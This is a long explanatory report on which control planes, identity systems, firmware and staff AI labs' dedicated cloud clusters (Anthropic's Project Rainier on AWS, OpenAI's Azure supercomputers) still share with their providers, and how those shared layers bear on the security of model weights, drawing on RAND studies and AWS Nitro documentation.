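# What dedicated AI clusters still share with their cloud provider: control planes, identity systems and firmware

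## What a dedicated cluster shares with the rest of the cloud

Training a frontier AI model takes tens of thousands of specialised chips working together for weeks or months. Some AI laboratories own this hardware. Others, including Anthropic and OpenAI, rent much of it from a cloud provider, a company such as Amazon, Microsoft or Google that runs data centres and sells computing to many customers. At the largest scale, the provider reserves a dedicated cluster of servers and accelerators (the chips that do the arithmetic) in its data centres for one customer.

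The most valuable thing on such a cluster is the set of model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the nonprofit research organisation RAND, notes that anyone who steals the weights needs only computing power and knowledge of the model's architecture to run it, and that the structure of the weights may reveal some of that architecture.

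Cloud engineers divide the machinery around the model weights into a data plane and a control plane. The data plane is the machines and network links that do the customer's work once configured. The control plane is the services that create, configure, move and delete computing resources. A lab that rents a dedicated cluster gets its own data plane but usually not its own control plane, so a lab with thousands of private servers may still depend on the same software that sets up a student's rented web server.

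"Dedicated" can therefore mean reserved machines, a reserved network or reserved management systems. With reserved machines, no other customer's programs run on the same servers. That alone prevents attacks in which another customer's program reads data the lab's programs leave behind on shared hardware. RAND cites LeftoverLocals, a flaw published in January 2024 that let a malicious program read private graphics-chip memory on a shared system, possibly including weights. With a reserved network, the links between the machines carry only the lab's traffic, either because the cables and switches are physically separate or because software keeps the traffic apart on shared ones. With reserved management systems, the provider runs a separate copy of the control plane, the login service and the update machinery for this customer, which is expensive and uncommon. When a provider advertises a dedicated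 cluster, it is safest to assume reserved machines, to ask about the network, and to expect shared management until somebody shows otherwise.

### One training job, step by step

To start a training run, an engineer at the lab first logs in. The lab keeps its staff in an identity tenant, which is one customer's directory of users, programs and permissions inside a provider's identity service. The lab decides who is in the directory, but the cloud provider (or a specialist company such as Okta) runs the service, which also handles other customers' logins. If the engineer's credentials are valid, the service issues a token, which is a short-lived digital pass, and signs it with a signing key. A signing key is a secret used to sign login tokens or firmware so that other systems accept them as real. Anyone who obtains the service's key can, in principle, forge tokens in other people's names.

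Her program uses the token to send a request to the control plane through an API, the interface that lets programs send commands to the cloud. The request might be for two thousand of the servers that the lab has reserved. The provider runs the control plane, and nearly always a single service takes requests from every customer in a region. The lab's reservation only changes which machines that service may assign. The control plane also attaches disks, sets network rules and deletes machines, so a forged or mistaken request can do serious damage.

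The servers run firmware, the low-level software that starts the hardware, before they run any of the lab's software. A baseboard management controller (BMC) turns on the power. It is a small computer on the server's board that controls the server even when the server is off. The provider reaches it over a management network, which is separate and used for powering, repairing and updating servers. Customers normally have no account on that network. The provider and its suppliers write the firmware, and they tend to install the same versions across large parts of the fleet. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, moves much of this work onto cards it designed, called Nitro. Some servers also offer attestation, which is signed evidence from the hardware of which firmware and software a machine has started. A lab can check that evidence itself, but the evidence is only as good as the root of trust, the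 hardware that performs the firmware checks on which all later checks depend.

Training spreads one model over many accelerators, which constantly exchange data over fast links. Software called a fabric manager must first configure these links, deciding which accelerators may exchange data and by what route. On a dedicated cluster, the links typically connect only that cluster's machines, but the provider often still runs the fabric manager, using a chip maker's software that other clusters also run. This is looser sharing than with the login service. One running login service serves many customers, so one failure can reach all of them at once. Separate copies of a fabric manager may all contain the same flaw, but an attacker has to reach each copy, or a supplier has to ship a bad update to every one of them.

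An orchestrator such as Kubernetes, which assigns jobs to machines and restarts them, then places the training program on the servers. A lab may run its own orchestrator, which no other customer uses, or buy a managed version whose central components the provider operates for many customers. Either way, anyone who controls the orchestrator can run a program of their choice on a machine that has the weights in memory.

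Every so often the job saves a checkpoint, a copy of the weights, so that a crash loses hours of work rather than weeks. Checkpoints commonly go to the provider's bulk storage service, which all its customers share, so the weights leave the reserved machines. Encryption helps if the people who run the storage do not also hold the keys, but the keys are usually kept in the provider's key management service, which is also shared. Old checkpoints also accumulate, and RAND counts them among the extra, less secure copies that let a thief bypass good defences elsewhere.

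At almost any time, at least one server in a cluster of this size has failed. The orchestrator restarts the server's work on another machine, and a technician who works for the provider or a contractor replaces the faulty part, may reinstall the firmware, and returns the server to service. The same technicians usually maintain other customers' servers too, using the same ticket queue and tools. If the fault is in software, the provider's engineers may need support access, which lets provider staff or contractors reach customer systems to fix faults. RAND points out that even maintenance or cleaning staff who aren't there to work on the sensitive system can be close enough to pose a risk if they have access to the right room.

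### Four harms and four questions

An attacker who takes control of one of these layers does not always get the weights. For example, if a storage service holds encrypted checkpoints but no keys, an attacker who seizes it cannot read the weights, but can delete the checkpoints and see how large the files are and when they arrive.

There are four harms to distinguish. The most serious is someone reading the weights, because a copy can't be taken back. Another is altering the code that handles the weights. This often makes it possible to read them, and an intruder who changes the training program can also change the model. A third is stopping the work, which requires no secrets and can happen by accident, through a faulty update or an expired certificate. The lab can normally recover, but it loses days while its chips sit idle. The least serious is someone learning only metadata, meaning facts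 about the work other than its content, such as how many machines a job uses, when it started and who logged in. A rival can still learn from metadata that a large run is under way, and an attacker can learn whose account is worth stealing.

Four questions then make one shared layer comparable with another:

- Who can operate this layer: the lab, the provider's staff, a contractor, a supplier, or anybody who steals a credential from one of them?
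- Which of the four harms does that control allow?
- How many machines or customers does one failure cover?
- Can the lab prevent misuse, or at least detect it?

Broadly, the provider's engineers and anyone with a suitable token can operate the control plane. It can allow all four harms, depending on how the lab has set up its keys and disks. One failure can affect a whole region. The lab can limit which commands its own staff may issue and can read a log of them, but it sees little of what the provider does internally. The lab probably sees even less of what happens on the management network, because the provider normally holds the only records of who did what there.

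### The inventory approach

The idea of listing every route to the weights, rather than guarding only the obvious ones, comes from RAND's 2024 study. RAND interviewed 32 experts, including security staff at frontier labs and national security officials, and identified 38 attack vectors (distinct ways to get the weights) in nine categories. It included a vector if the researchers found a real attack that used it, if most experts who commented thought it new but likely, or if several experts vouched for cases that are not public. A full list is useful because the routes are largely independent, so strong passwords, for example, do not stop a bribed technician.

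RAND wrote for the labs and not for their landlords, and it confined itself to theft. Of the four harms, then, its list covers reading the weights, and covers altered code only as a step towards that. Sabotage and outages fall outside it. Nor did RAND sort the vectors by who operates the system under attack, but several of them plainly run through a provider's shared layers:

- The services and equipment an organisation uses. The examples include ChaosDB, a flaw in Microsoft's Azure cloud that allowed outsiders to take over customers' accounts, and Storm-0558, in which attackers forged login tokens with a stolen key.
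- Vendors with access to the organisation's information or systems.
- Secret material that undermines a whole protocol, such as the signing key for widely used firmware.
- Flaws in the access control system itself.
- Alternative, less secure ways in, such as account recovery or emergency access.
- Physical access to the servers.

RAND divides attackers into five classes of operational capacity: amateurs (OC1), professional opportunists (OC2), crime syndicates or insiders (OC3), ordinary operations of leading state-backed groups (OC4), and top-priority operations of the most capable states (OC5). It scored each attack vector for each class from 1 to 5, as a rough likelihood that a single operation would succeed. It rated eight of the 38 vectors as likely infeasible for OC1 to OC3 but feasible for OC4 or OC5.

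Shared systems appear to vary widely in how hard they are to attack. RAND expects only a few capable states to break foundational encryption, and thinks that probably only very well-resourced attackers could steal secret material on which a whole protocol depends. Once an attacker has broken an authentication scheme, though, using the break again takes little effort, and RAND imagines thousands of uses a year. Neglected alternative logins take patience to find, but getting in through them should then be fairly easy. Vendors also look easy to compromise. In 2022 the group Lapsus$, some of whose members were teenagers, got into Okta through an outside company that had access to Okta's systems. On this evidence, far weaker attackers can compromise a provider's people and contractors than can break its cryptography.

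These scores assume that the victim is an average technology company with basic security. A large cloud provider presumably defends itself better, so a single attempt against one is less likely to work than the score suggests, but a provider with thousands of customers also attracts many more attempts. The experts disagreed far more about supply chains, physical access and human spies than about ordinary hacking, and more about OC4 and OC5 than about the weaker classes. RAND also warned that feasibility could change substantially over time.

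To match the five classes there are five security levels, each with a benchmark list of defences. Their demands on cloud hosting rise steeply.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | What it asks of cloud hosting |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs (OC1) | Weights mainly in a standard provider's data centres |
| SL2 | Most opportunistic professionals (OC2) | Standard guarded data centres; encryption keys in a key management system |
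| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders (OC3) | A cloud network dedicated to sensitive data; no machines in common with other organisations |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state-backed groups (OC4) | A physically separate setup, in its own room at least; hardware limits on outgoing data |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states (OC5) | Complete network isolation, or special hardware that cannot output the weights |

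A dedicated cluster meets SL3's requirement for separate machines almost by definition. The network requirement is harder to meet, because RAND's example of a suitable network is AWS GovCloud as opposed to standard AWS. GovCloud is a partition, a group of cloud regions with its own accounts, identity service and control plane. SL3 also requires any supplier whose staff, code or services could reach sensitive material to be as secure as the lab itself, and on a rented cluster that includes the provider. For SL4, RAND suspected that standard cloud service would not be enough, but that a "more boutique service" might be. SL4 also bars third parties from the protected setup, which is hard to reconcile with repairs by the provider's technicians. As of 2024, no one could meet SL5.

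Confidential computing is the defence that most directly addresses a provider's power. SL4 includes it, and the experts overwhelmingly favoured it. The chip generates the encryption key inside a protected area, keeps it there, and runs only code audited and signed in advance. The provider can then operate the machine without being able to read what is on it. In mid-2024 the versions for graphics chips did not protect against physical attack, so they offered less protection against a technician than against a remote administrator.

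### What changes when the secret is an idea

Much of this scheme relies on the size of the weights. In one RAND example for SL3, a server may send out only 400 kilobytes an hour, so a one-terabyte model would take about 285 years to leak. RAND recommends allowing for the useful part being ten times smaller, in which case the leak would still take nearly thirty years.

*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), from the same organisation, covers secrets that can be much smaller. Algorithmic insights are the techniques and design know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper, and some of them fit in a few sentences. Under the same 400-kilobyte limit, a ten-kilobyte description gets out in ninety seconds. Insights also sit in code, documents, chat and people's heads, so there is no single store to lock. Drawing on 20 experts, the paper identifies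 44 attack vectors and defines five insight security levels, which a lab adds to the levels for weights. The experts rated spying through people as highly feasible for every class of attacker, including amateurs. The main remedy is compartmentalisation, which means keeping each insight in fewer places and letting fewer people know all of it.

A thief can use stolen weights immediately but gets only one model, whereas a stolen training method can improve every later model if the thief has the chips, data and engineers to use it. This means that more of the systems a rented cluster shares with its provider matter for security. A support ticket with a configuration file attached, or an error log in the provider's monitoring tool, may contain the method even though it contains no weights. Metadata also seems less harmless, since Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that outsiders can partly infer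 a model's architecture from its outputs and response times. A provider's staff can observe much more about a job.

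## Project Rainier: Anthropic's cluster inside AWS

Project Rainier is the cluster that AWS built with Anthropic, the lab that makes the Claude models. When it became fully operational in October 2025, it had nearly 500,000 Trainium2 chips, which are accelerators designed by AWS. According to Amazon, that is more than five times the computing power Anthropic used to train its earlier models. The chips are in several data centres in the United States, including a site in St. Joseph County, Indiana. Amazon expected Claude to run on more than 1 million Trainium2 chips by the end of 2025, and has since said that it does. That figure includes chips used to answer users' questions, so Rainier itself may not have doubled in size.

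Each server holds 16 chips. Four servers make an UltraServer, whose 64 chips exchange data over fast cables called NeuronLinks. A second network, Elastic Fabric Adapter (EFA), connects the UltraServers to one another, both inside a data centre and between data centres. Dividing 500,000 by 16 gives about 31,000 servers, and dividing by 64 gives about 7,800 UltraServers. (Amazon also writes of "tens of thousands" of UltraServers, which doesn't fit its own chip count. It probably meant servers.)

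AWS has to start, check, update and repair all 31,000 servers. If each server needed one repair a year (an illustrative assumption, not an AWS figure), technicians would handle about 85 repairs a day.

A thief would not need to reach many of the servers. *Amazon EC2 Trn2 instances and UltraServers*, AWS's product description for this type of server, lists 16 chips with 1.5 terabytes of memory in total. That is enough to hold a one-terabyte model, the size RAND used in its example of a slow leak. A large training run would normally spread the weights over many servers, but a server that runs the model for users could plausibly hold a full copy.

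AWS rents the same servers to other customers under the name Trn2. It does so through EC2 (Elastic Compute Cloud), which also provides its ordinary virtual machines, and Amazon describes Rainier as an "EC2 UltraCluster of Trainium2 UltraServers". This overlap is the best public evidence about what Rainier shares with the rest of AWS. Rainier's servers appear to be a standard AWS product in unusually large numbers, and AWS manages its standard products with the Nitro System.

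### How the Nitro System runs a server

In older cloud servers, the provider's management software runs on the same processors as the customer's programs. In a Nitro server, the customer's programs run on the main board, and separate Nitro Cards handle all of the server's outside connections. AWS's *The components of the Nitro System* describes the parts in enough detail to follow a server from power-on to a running job.

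When a server powers on, the Nitro Security Chip on its main board holds the main processors in reset, along with the baseboard management controller (BMC) if there is one. The Nitro Controller, the most important card and the server's root of trust, starts first. It begins with code fixed in its chip at manufacture and checks each further piece of firmware before running it. A security module releases the keys for the next stage only if the firmware has not changed. If it has changed, AWS's system immediately takes the server out of service. Otherwise, the Controller checks the firmware of the main board and the BMC, after which the Security Chip lets the main processors start.

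Next, the Controller loads the Nitro Hypervisor onto the main board. A hypervisor is software that divides a server into virtual machines and keeps them apart. This one starts and stops virtual machines, allocates processors and memory to them, and assigns them accelerators such as Trainium chips. AWS left out nearly everything else, including network software, a general-purpose file system and a shell (a prompt for typing commands), so engineers cannot log in to it.

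Other Nitro Cards carry and encrypt the server's network and storage traffic. AWS says the encryption keys exist in readable form only in the cards' temporary memory, where neither AWS staff nor the customer's programs can reach them. The Security Chip also prevents the main processors from rewriting the server's firmware, so a customer who rents a whole machine can't leave altered firmware behind for the next customer.

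All administration goes through the Nitro Controller, the only gateway between the server and AWS's control planes. It accepts a fixed set of API commands over a dedicated network, checks each sender's identity and permissions, and logs each command. According to AWS's *Passive communications design*, the Controller never opens a connection itself. Even routine measurements leave the server only when the control plane requests them, so any attempt to connect out is a sign of a fault or an intruder and sets off an alarm.

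AWS can also replace the cards' firmware and the entire hypervisor while the customer's programs keep running, with little noticeable effect. This lets AWS fix security holes quickly without interrupting a training run. It also means the software underneath Anthropic's work can change without Anthropic doing anything or necessarily knowing.

Of the four harms, this design mainly addresses reading the weights and altering the code that handles them. It does less to prevent someone from stopping the work, because the administrative commands are meant to start and stop machines. It also does not hide metadata, since the control plane collects operating data from every server and AWS needs some of that data to run the cluster.

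### What Rainier has in common with the rest of AWS

AWS runs separate control planes for some customers, for example in its European Sovereign Cloud. Neither AWS nor Anthropic has said that Rainier has one, and Rainier's public description as an EC2 cluster suggests that it doesn't. If it doesn't, Rainier shares at least five layers with the rest of AWS. The last column below describes the worst case for each layer and is an inference from how that layer works.

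| Layer | What Anthropic can change | What AWS can change | What control of it could allow |
|---|---|---|---|
| EC2 API | Which of its people and programs may send which commands | The service itself, and which machines it assigns | Stopping or deleting servers; starting an intruder's program on them |
| Account permissions (IAM) | Its own users, roles and permissions | The service that checks every request | All four harms, by acting as Anthropic |
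| Key management (KMS) | Who may use each key, and for what | The service that holds and applies the keys | Reading stored weights, if the attacker also has the files; making checkpoints unreadable |
| Virtual networking (VPC) | Which machines may communicate | The software and cards that enforce those rules | Opening a way out for the weights; cutting servers off |
| Nitro firmware and its release pipeline | Nothing | All of it, through AWS's review, signing and deployment process | All four harms |

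Anthropic has substantial control over the first four layers, but only through configuration. AWS writes and runs the services that apply those settings, so Anthropic shares the risk of a fault like the one that caused the AWS outage of October 2025.

For most attackers, though, Anthropic is probably an easier way in than AWS. Someone who steals a powerful Anthropic credential does not have to defeat Nitro, because AWS's systems will treat the thief as the customer. The customer's staff still have the kind of access that AWS has denied its own staff. For example, EC2 lets them troubleshoot a machine through its serial console, a text connection that works when the machine's network does not.

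AWS's remedy is attestation. *AWS re:Invent 2025*, Kazuya's transcript of a talk by two AWS employees, explains how it works. The customer prepares a disk image containing approved software and receives a set of measurements, or digital fingerprints, of that software. A machine started from the image can later obtain a signed document with its own measurements. KMS compares the two sets and releases the key to the weights only if they match. A thief who had an administrator's password but ran the wrong software would not get the key. AWS extended this method to GPU and AI-accelerator servers in 2025, but Anthropic has not said whether Rainier uses it.

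KMS is still an AWS service in that arrangement. AWS's *Nitro System security in context* presents CloudHSM, which keeps a customer's keys in separate hardware modules, as an alternative. The talk's presenters said that customers may also use their own key store if they build the attestation check themselves. Either choice would reduce what a failure in KMS could expose. Anthropic could also schedule its jobs on Amazon's managed Kubernetes service, which supports these servers, but it would then depend on one more shared layer.

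Unlike the other layers, the fifth has no settings that Anthropic can change. AWS's chip designers make the hardware, and dedicated AWS teams write the firmware. The cards run only firmware that AWS has signed, which keeps out an ordinary intruder but doesn't protect against a bad release that AWS approves. Since Trn2 is a standard product, Rainier's cards probably run much the same firmware as those in other customers' servers.

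Some copies of Claude's weights are also outside Anthropic's accounts. AWS sells access to Claude through Bedrock, its service for using AI models from several companies. *Exploring the zero operator access design of Mantle*, which describes AWS's newest software for running models on Bedrock, explains that the models run in a Bedrock account that their developers can't enter. AWS designed Mantle without any operator login and requires attestation from the services that handle weights. It has not said which models run on Mantle. Anthropic therefore can't set the permissions for the copies on Bedrock, and even perfect isolation of Rainier would not protect them.

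### What NCC Group examined

Nearly all of this description of Nitro comes from AWS. The main outside check is a review by NCC Group, a British security consultancy that AWS hired in late 2022. Redford and Kuan (2023), in *Affirmations sur les API et la sécurité d'AWS Nitro System*, the French edition of NCC Group's report, assessed seven claims:

- No employee of the provider can log in to the underlying host.
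- No administrative API can reach customer content on the host.
- No employee has a way to read customer content on a server's local storage or on encrypted network disks.
- No employee has a way to read encrypted data as it crosses the network.
- Using the administrative APIs always requires authentication and permission.
- AWS always logs that use.
- Hosts run only tested and signed software from an authorised deployment service, and no employee can put code on a host directly.

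NCC Group concluded that the design fully supports all seven. According to the report, AWS also limits what staff with access can do. An operator receives a token that covers particular machines and soon expires. Changing who may receive which token requires the same peer review as changing the software. Quotas limit how many machines one person can affect in a given period, so that a malicious operator could do about as much damage as a small hardware failure. There is no emergency procedure for bypassing these controls. On a cluster of 31,000 servers, the quotas should prevent one rogue operator from stopping everything at once, though Redford and Kuan do not say how large the quotas are.

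NCC Group's review did not cover the EC2 control services in general, the Nitro Hypervisor, the Nitro Cards, the firmware and software on them, or the physical security of the buildings. The reviewers interviewed several senior Nitro engineers, including the lead engineer, and read AWS's design documents. They read some of these documents only on an AWS system and took no copies. They did no hands-on testing and did not examine the code in depth. They state that they cannot vouch for the accuracy of what AWS told them or confirm that AWS built the system as designed.

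They also gave no assurance about later changes to the technology or departures from policy, whether voluntary or forced. This limit matters more for a frontier lab than for most customers. Each of the seven claims concerns what an employee or an API can do under the present design. If its executives decided to or a government ordered it, AWS could write, approve and sign firmware with a new capability, and the cards would accept it. AWS's service terms include the restriction on operator access, so a customer that discovered a breach would have a contract to enforce.

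The review is decent evidence against the simplest threat, a curious or bribed administrator who logs in and copies the weights. Outsiders questioned the engineers who built the system and found no login that would allow this, and no way to add one unnoticed. The review is much weaker evidence that the code has no exploitable flaws, and it provides no evidence about physical attacks.

In late 2025, a public argument about Anthropic's security commitments centred on physical access. Under the policy then in force, Anthropic promised to protect the weights of certain models against most attackers, including corporate espionage teams, but excluded "sophisticated" insiders, people with access to systems that process the weights. A critic objected on an online forum that copies of Claude were in many Amazon, Google and Microsoft data centres, where an espionage team with an executive's backing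 could get physical access to the machines and extract the weights. He argued that such people were not insiders in any normal sense, so Anthropic was breaking its promise, though he estimated only about a 6% chance that any of the three companies would judge an attempt worth the risk within a year. An Anthropic employee answered that the policy did place this threat out of scope. Another participant replied that AWS's controls made the attack unrealistic, because Nitro has no all-powerful account to misuse even during maintenance, NCC Group had confirmed the design, and standing next to a server does not give someone access to its data. This reply answers concerns about individual administrators well, but it doesn't address the critic's scenario of people with an executive's help and physical access to the hardware, which NCC Group had excluded from its review.

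Staff must pass two-factor authentication at least twice to reach an AWS data centre floor, visitors have an escort throughout, and AWS logs and audits its employees' physical access. Those measures should stop an outsider and deter a lone technician. They are less likely to stop an executive who could order the guards to stand aside, and a customer has no obvious way to check for that.

### The proof behind the Nitro Isolation Engine

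AWS has since produced stronger evidence about one part of the code, the Nitro Isolation Engine. This small program sits beneath the Nitro Hypervisor and controls which memory each virtual machine can use by managing the tables that translate the virtual machine's memory addresses into locations in the server's physical memory. The rest of the hypervisor has to go through the Isolation Engine to make changes and can't read customers' memory itself, so a flaw elsewhere in the hypervisor should no longer expose a customer's data.

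AWS checked the program by formal verification, in which a computer checks a mathematical proof that the code behaves as its specification requires for every possible input. Testing can only try some of the inputs. Mulligan (2025), in *Nitro Isolation Engine*, put the models and proofs at about 260,000 lines, and Wilson (2026), in *Overview of the AWS Nitro System*, put them at 330,000. The proof establishes several properties:

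- The code does what its specification requires, without crashing or misusing memory.
- One virtual machine's private data stays confidential. Formally, if two runs differ only in that private data, nobody outside the machine can tell them apart, except through information the machine is allowed to release.
- Operations that change one virtual machine leave the private state of another untouched.

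Proofs of this kind depend on assumptions, including that the compiler correctly turns the source code into a program and that the hardware works as described. Saidi also notes in *AWS Nitro Isolation Engine* that the proof so far covers only the core operations for starting, running and shutting down a virtual machine. AWS intends to extend the proof and to let third parties inspect the source code and the proofs. This would provide some of what the NCC Group review lacked, because outsiders could examine the code itself instead of AWS's account of it.

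The proof has limited relevance to Rainier. AWS offers the Isolation Engine on servers with its Graviton5 processor, which it announced in December 2025. Rainier was fully operational in October 2025, so its original servers can't contain that processor and presumably do not run the verified code. One of the engine's main tasks, keeping different customers on the same server apart, is also less important on machines used by a single customer. The other task, keeping AWS's own software away from the customer's memory, would be just as valuable on a dedicated cluster.

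The proof also covers only the program that divides up a server's main memory, but a training job keeps most of its weights in the accelerators' own memory.

### Chip memory and the links between chips

AWS extends its claim about operators to accelerators. It stated in 2024 that no Amazon employee has any mechanism to access data customers send to an accelerator or GPU, and named Trainium among the chips covered. Wilson's slides repeat the claim for "AI accelerators" in general. Taken literally, it covers weights in Trainium2's memory. The seven claims in NCC Group's review do not specifically mention accelerators, although the second, about customer content on the host, might include them. The review was also published well over a year before Trainium2 became available.

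A claim that no mechanism exists is different from a claim that the data is encrypted. The first means that AWS has given its staff no tool for reading the chips' memory. Encryption would also protect against somebody who finds a flaw or attaches equipment to the hardware. AWS's 2024 statement treats this as a separate requirement. It lists three principles for secure AI infrastructure:

- The provider must have no access to the AI data.
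- Customers must be able to keep the data from their own staff.
- The links between accelerators must be protected, and those reachable from outside must carry encrypted data.

AWS considered that Nitro already met the first principle. For the third, it announced that Trainium2 would offer secure communication between chips and that customers would be able to decrypt weights directly into an accelerator after a check of the software. The attestation AWS introduced in 2025 provides that check. It is less clear whether AWS delivered the secure communication between chips. AWS states in its Trn2 product description that all EFA traffic is encrypted, which covers the connections between UltraServers, but it does not say this about NeuronLink or the chips' memory.

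This gap matters because an UltraServer's chips exchange pieces of the model, or of the calculations on it, during training. According to AWS's *Trainium2 Architecture Guide for NKI*, each chip has 96 gibibytes (about 103 gigabytes) of its own memory and 128 engines that move data within the chip and between chips. The data the chips exchange travels over NeuronLink, so it presumably does not pass through the Nitro Cards that encrypt everything else. NeuronLink cables run between separate servers, where a technician can reach them, so they seem to be the kind of link AWS's third principle covers.

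Reading useful data from such a cable would be hard. The signals are very fast, each link carries only part of the model, and interrupting one would probably cause an error that someone investigates. A state intelligence service with someone inside the building might manage it, but a criminal group almost certainly would not. AWS may also encrypt the links without saying so publicly. On the public evidence, the claim that no operator can reach the weights covers Trainium2, but the claim that the hardware encrypts them everywhere outside the processor does not.

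### What neither company has published

Neither Anthropic nor AWS has published an account of Rainier's management systems. Outsiders infer most of what they know from AWS's general documents, assuming that Rainier works like any other group of Trn2 servers. That assumption is reasonable, but at this scale AWS may well have built custom systems, which could be more isolated than the standard product or less mature.

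The most basic unknown is whether Anthropic's commands go to the same EC2 control plane as other customers' commands in the region, or to a copy reserved for Rainier. It is also unclear how much of the cluster is reserved for Anthropic, because Amazon names no other user but also writes of keeping the capacity "available to customers". The companies also have not said whether the EFA switches carry only Rainier's traffic.

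AWS also has not said whether new Nitro firmware reaches Rainier at the same time as other servers, or whether Anthropic can delay a release, inspect it first or find out that it has been installed. A staged release would limit the damage from faulty firmware, which could otherwise stop 31,000 servers at once.

Another open question is whether Anthropic could detect misuse. Nitro logs every administrative command, but the log belongs to AWS's Nitro team, which watches it for suspicious patterns. If Anthropic received a copy of the entries for its own servers, it could check whether anybody had tampered with them. Otherwise it depends on AWS to notice and report abuse by AWS's own staff. The companies also haven't said who repairs Rainier's servers or who controls the keys to its checkpoints.

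Some of this secrecy is sensible, since a detailed map of the management systems would help an attacker. Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer said during the 2025 dispute that the company applies the same standard in its cloud environments as elsewhere and that he could not discuss specific partnerships. But other facts would be of little use to an attacker, such as whether an independent reviewer has tested Trn2 servers as AWS built them, or whether Anthropic sees the administrative log.

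## The Azure supercomputers built for OpenAI

Since 2019, Microsoft has built supercomputers in its Azure cloud for OpenAI. It built the first for OpenAI alone, but OpenAI shares the newest and largest with other users, including a Microsoft team that develops its own frontier models.

The first machine had 10,000 Nvidia V100 GPUs. In *Inside Microsoft AI hardware innovation*, Russinovich, Azure's chief technology officer, ranks it fifth among the world's supercomputers in May 2020. He next lists a machine with 14,400 H100 GPUs, which came third in the TOP500 ranking of November 2023. It was part of a larger system that Microsoft was building to train OpenAI's next models. By May 2024, he says, Azure had added the equivalent of about thirty more 14,400-GPU machines.

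On 9 October 2025, Microsoft (2025) announced a cluster of 4,608 of Nvidia's newer GB300 GPUs, in 64 racks, "for OpenAI workloads". Buck's *Microsoft Azure Unveils World’s First NVIDIA GB300 NVL72 Supercomputing Cluster for OpenAI* describes it as purpose-built for OpenAI's most demanding inference, which means running finished models for users. Each rack runs 18 virtual machines and has 37 terabytes of fast memory, or about 2 terabytes per virtual machine. Each virtual machine can therefore hold a full copy of a one-terabyte model, as Rainier's servers can, and a cluster that serves users probably holds many copies at once.

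"Purpose-built" describes the cluster's design and doesn't mean that only OpenAI will ever use it. Microsoft sells the same type of virtual machine, ND GB300 v6, to other customers, and called this cluster "the first of many". Like Rainier's servers at AWS, these machines are a standard product reserved in a large block, so Microsoft presumably manages them with its standard tools.

### Fairwater and its other users

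Fairwater is Microsoft's name for a type of data centre in which all the GPUs form one cluster. The Atlanta site began operating in October 2025. Microsoft had announced the Wisconsin site first, but it took longer to open. Microsoft brought equipment online there in April 2026 and declared the site fully operational in June, with a second building next door due in 2028 (Microsoft, 2026). In late 2025 Microsoft was already describing the two sites as linked, but they probably did not work as a full pair until the spring or summer of 2026.

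These sites are part of a fast-growing fleet. iXBT's *Microsoft утроит мощности дата-центров за 5 лет* (2026), citing Bloomberg, puts the capacity of Microsoft's data centres at about 12 gigawatts in September 2026, with 38 gigawatts planned by 2032. Microsoft opened 88 data centres in its 2026 financial year, or one every four days. Building at that speed gives it a strong reason to manage all of them in the same way.

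Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta* lists Fairwater's users as OpenAI, the Microsoft AI Superintelligence Team, Copilot and "other leading AI workloads". Microsoft has not said whether each user gets a fixed block of servers or whether servers move between users as demand changes. In *Infinite scale*, Microsoft favours "fungibility" and the "dynamic allocation" of work across the combined system, which sounds more like the second arrangement. If so, old data or altered firmware could reach the next user each time a server is reassigned.

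Each Fairwater site also puts its GPUs on what Microsoft calls a single flat network. If two users share a site at the same time, software settings probably have to keep them apart, because the network has few physical divisions. The switches run SONiC, Microsoft's operating system for network switches, so a flaw in it could well affect other parts of Azure too.

### What the wide-area network separates and joins

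Microsoft links the sites with an AI wide-area network (AI WAN) that runs over dedicated fibre-optic cables. Microsoft says the fibre totals 120,000 miles. Some of it is new, and some is repurposed fibre that the company acquired years ago.

The AI WAN separates AI work from the rest of the cloud's traffic, so that email and websites can't slow a training run. Microsoft compares it to a carpool lane, which fits because such a lane keeps most cars out but many drivers still share it. Customers can choose among networks within a rack, within a site or between sites. When Microsoft announced the AI WAN, it did not say whether each customer gets separate channels or whether it encrypts traffic on the fibre.

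Microsoft's network connects Atlanta to Wisconsin, to earlier generations of AI supercomputers and to Azure's data centres in general. A job can therefore spread over several sites, some of them many states apart.

During training, each GPU works on its own slice of the data and then shares its results so that all of them can update the model together. When a job spans two sites, some of those results have to cross the WAN. RAND's stricter security levels rely on hardware that limits how much data can leave a protected setup. Such a limit cannot be placed between two halves of one training run, so it would have to surround both sites and the fibre between them. Microsoft has not described a boundary of that kind.

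### How data moves inside the clusters

OpenAI and Microsoft have published far more about the network inside their largest training clusters. Araujo, Chow and colleagues (2026), in *Resilient AI Supercomputer Networking using MRC and SRv6*, describe a protocol called Multipath Reliable Connection (MRC), which the two companies developed with chip makers. OpenAI's *Supercomputer networking to accelerate large scale AI training* (2026) lists Fairwater among the places where MRC is in use, along with a site in Abilene, Texas, that OpenAI uses with Oracle's cloud business. (The GB300 cluster uses InfiniBand, a different kind of network with its own management software.)

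In most data centres, switches constantly exchange information about which routes work, and each switch calculates where to send traffic. With MRC, the network card in the sending server chooses the routes instead. The card spreads one transfer over hundreds of paths and writes the list of switches for each packet into the packet's address. Each switch finds its own entry, removes it, and looks up the next one in a table that engineers set at installation and almost never change. If a packet is lost, the card stops using that path and sends test packets to check whether it has recovered. This takes microseconds, while an ordinary network might need seconds or tens of seconds to route around a failure.

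With MRC, training has continued through network failures. During a run on 75,000 GPUs, operators had to reboot four switches in the upper tier, one of which had stopped forwarding data while still appearing to be on. Training slowed briefly when that switch failed, but the reboot had no effect on training. In a run on 50,000 GPUs, a faulty optical part briefly cut links to three of the servers in use. The job slowed by about a quarter for a minute, then recovered. OpenAI says that before MRC, losing a link between a server and its nearest switch would have ended the job.

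The companies that built the system supplied these figures, but nothing about them looks implausible. They are good evidence about accidents but provide little evidence about intruders. MRC reduces the damage that faulty switch software can do, but it makes the network depend more on the servers, whose network cards choose routes using a configuration file on each machine. Every server also runs an agent called Clustermapper, and together these agents test every link in the network every millisecond. A bad update to Clustermapper could reach the whole cluster.

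Staff are also shared. Araujo and colleagues wanted "very small teams" to be able to run the networks of several supercomputers, each with many thousands of switches. This is efficient, but an attacker who steals one engineer's credentials may be able to get into more than one cluster. It isn't clear which company employs these teams. OpenAI writes that "we" rebooted the switches, so its own engineers probably do some of the work, at least at some sites.

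### Azure's management chain

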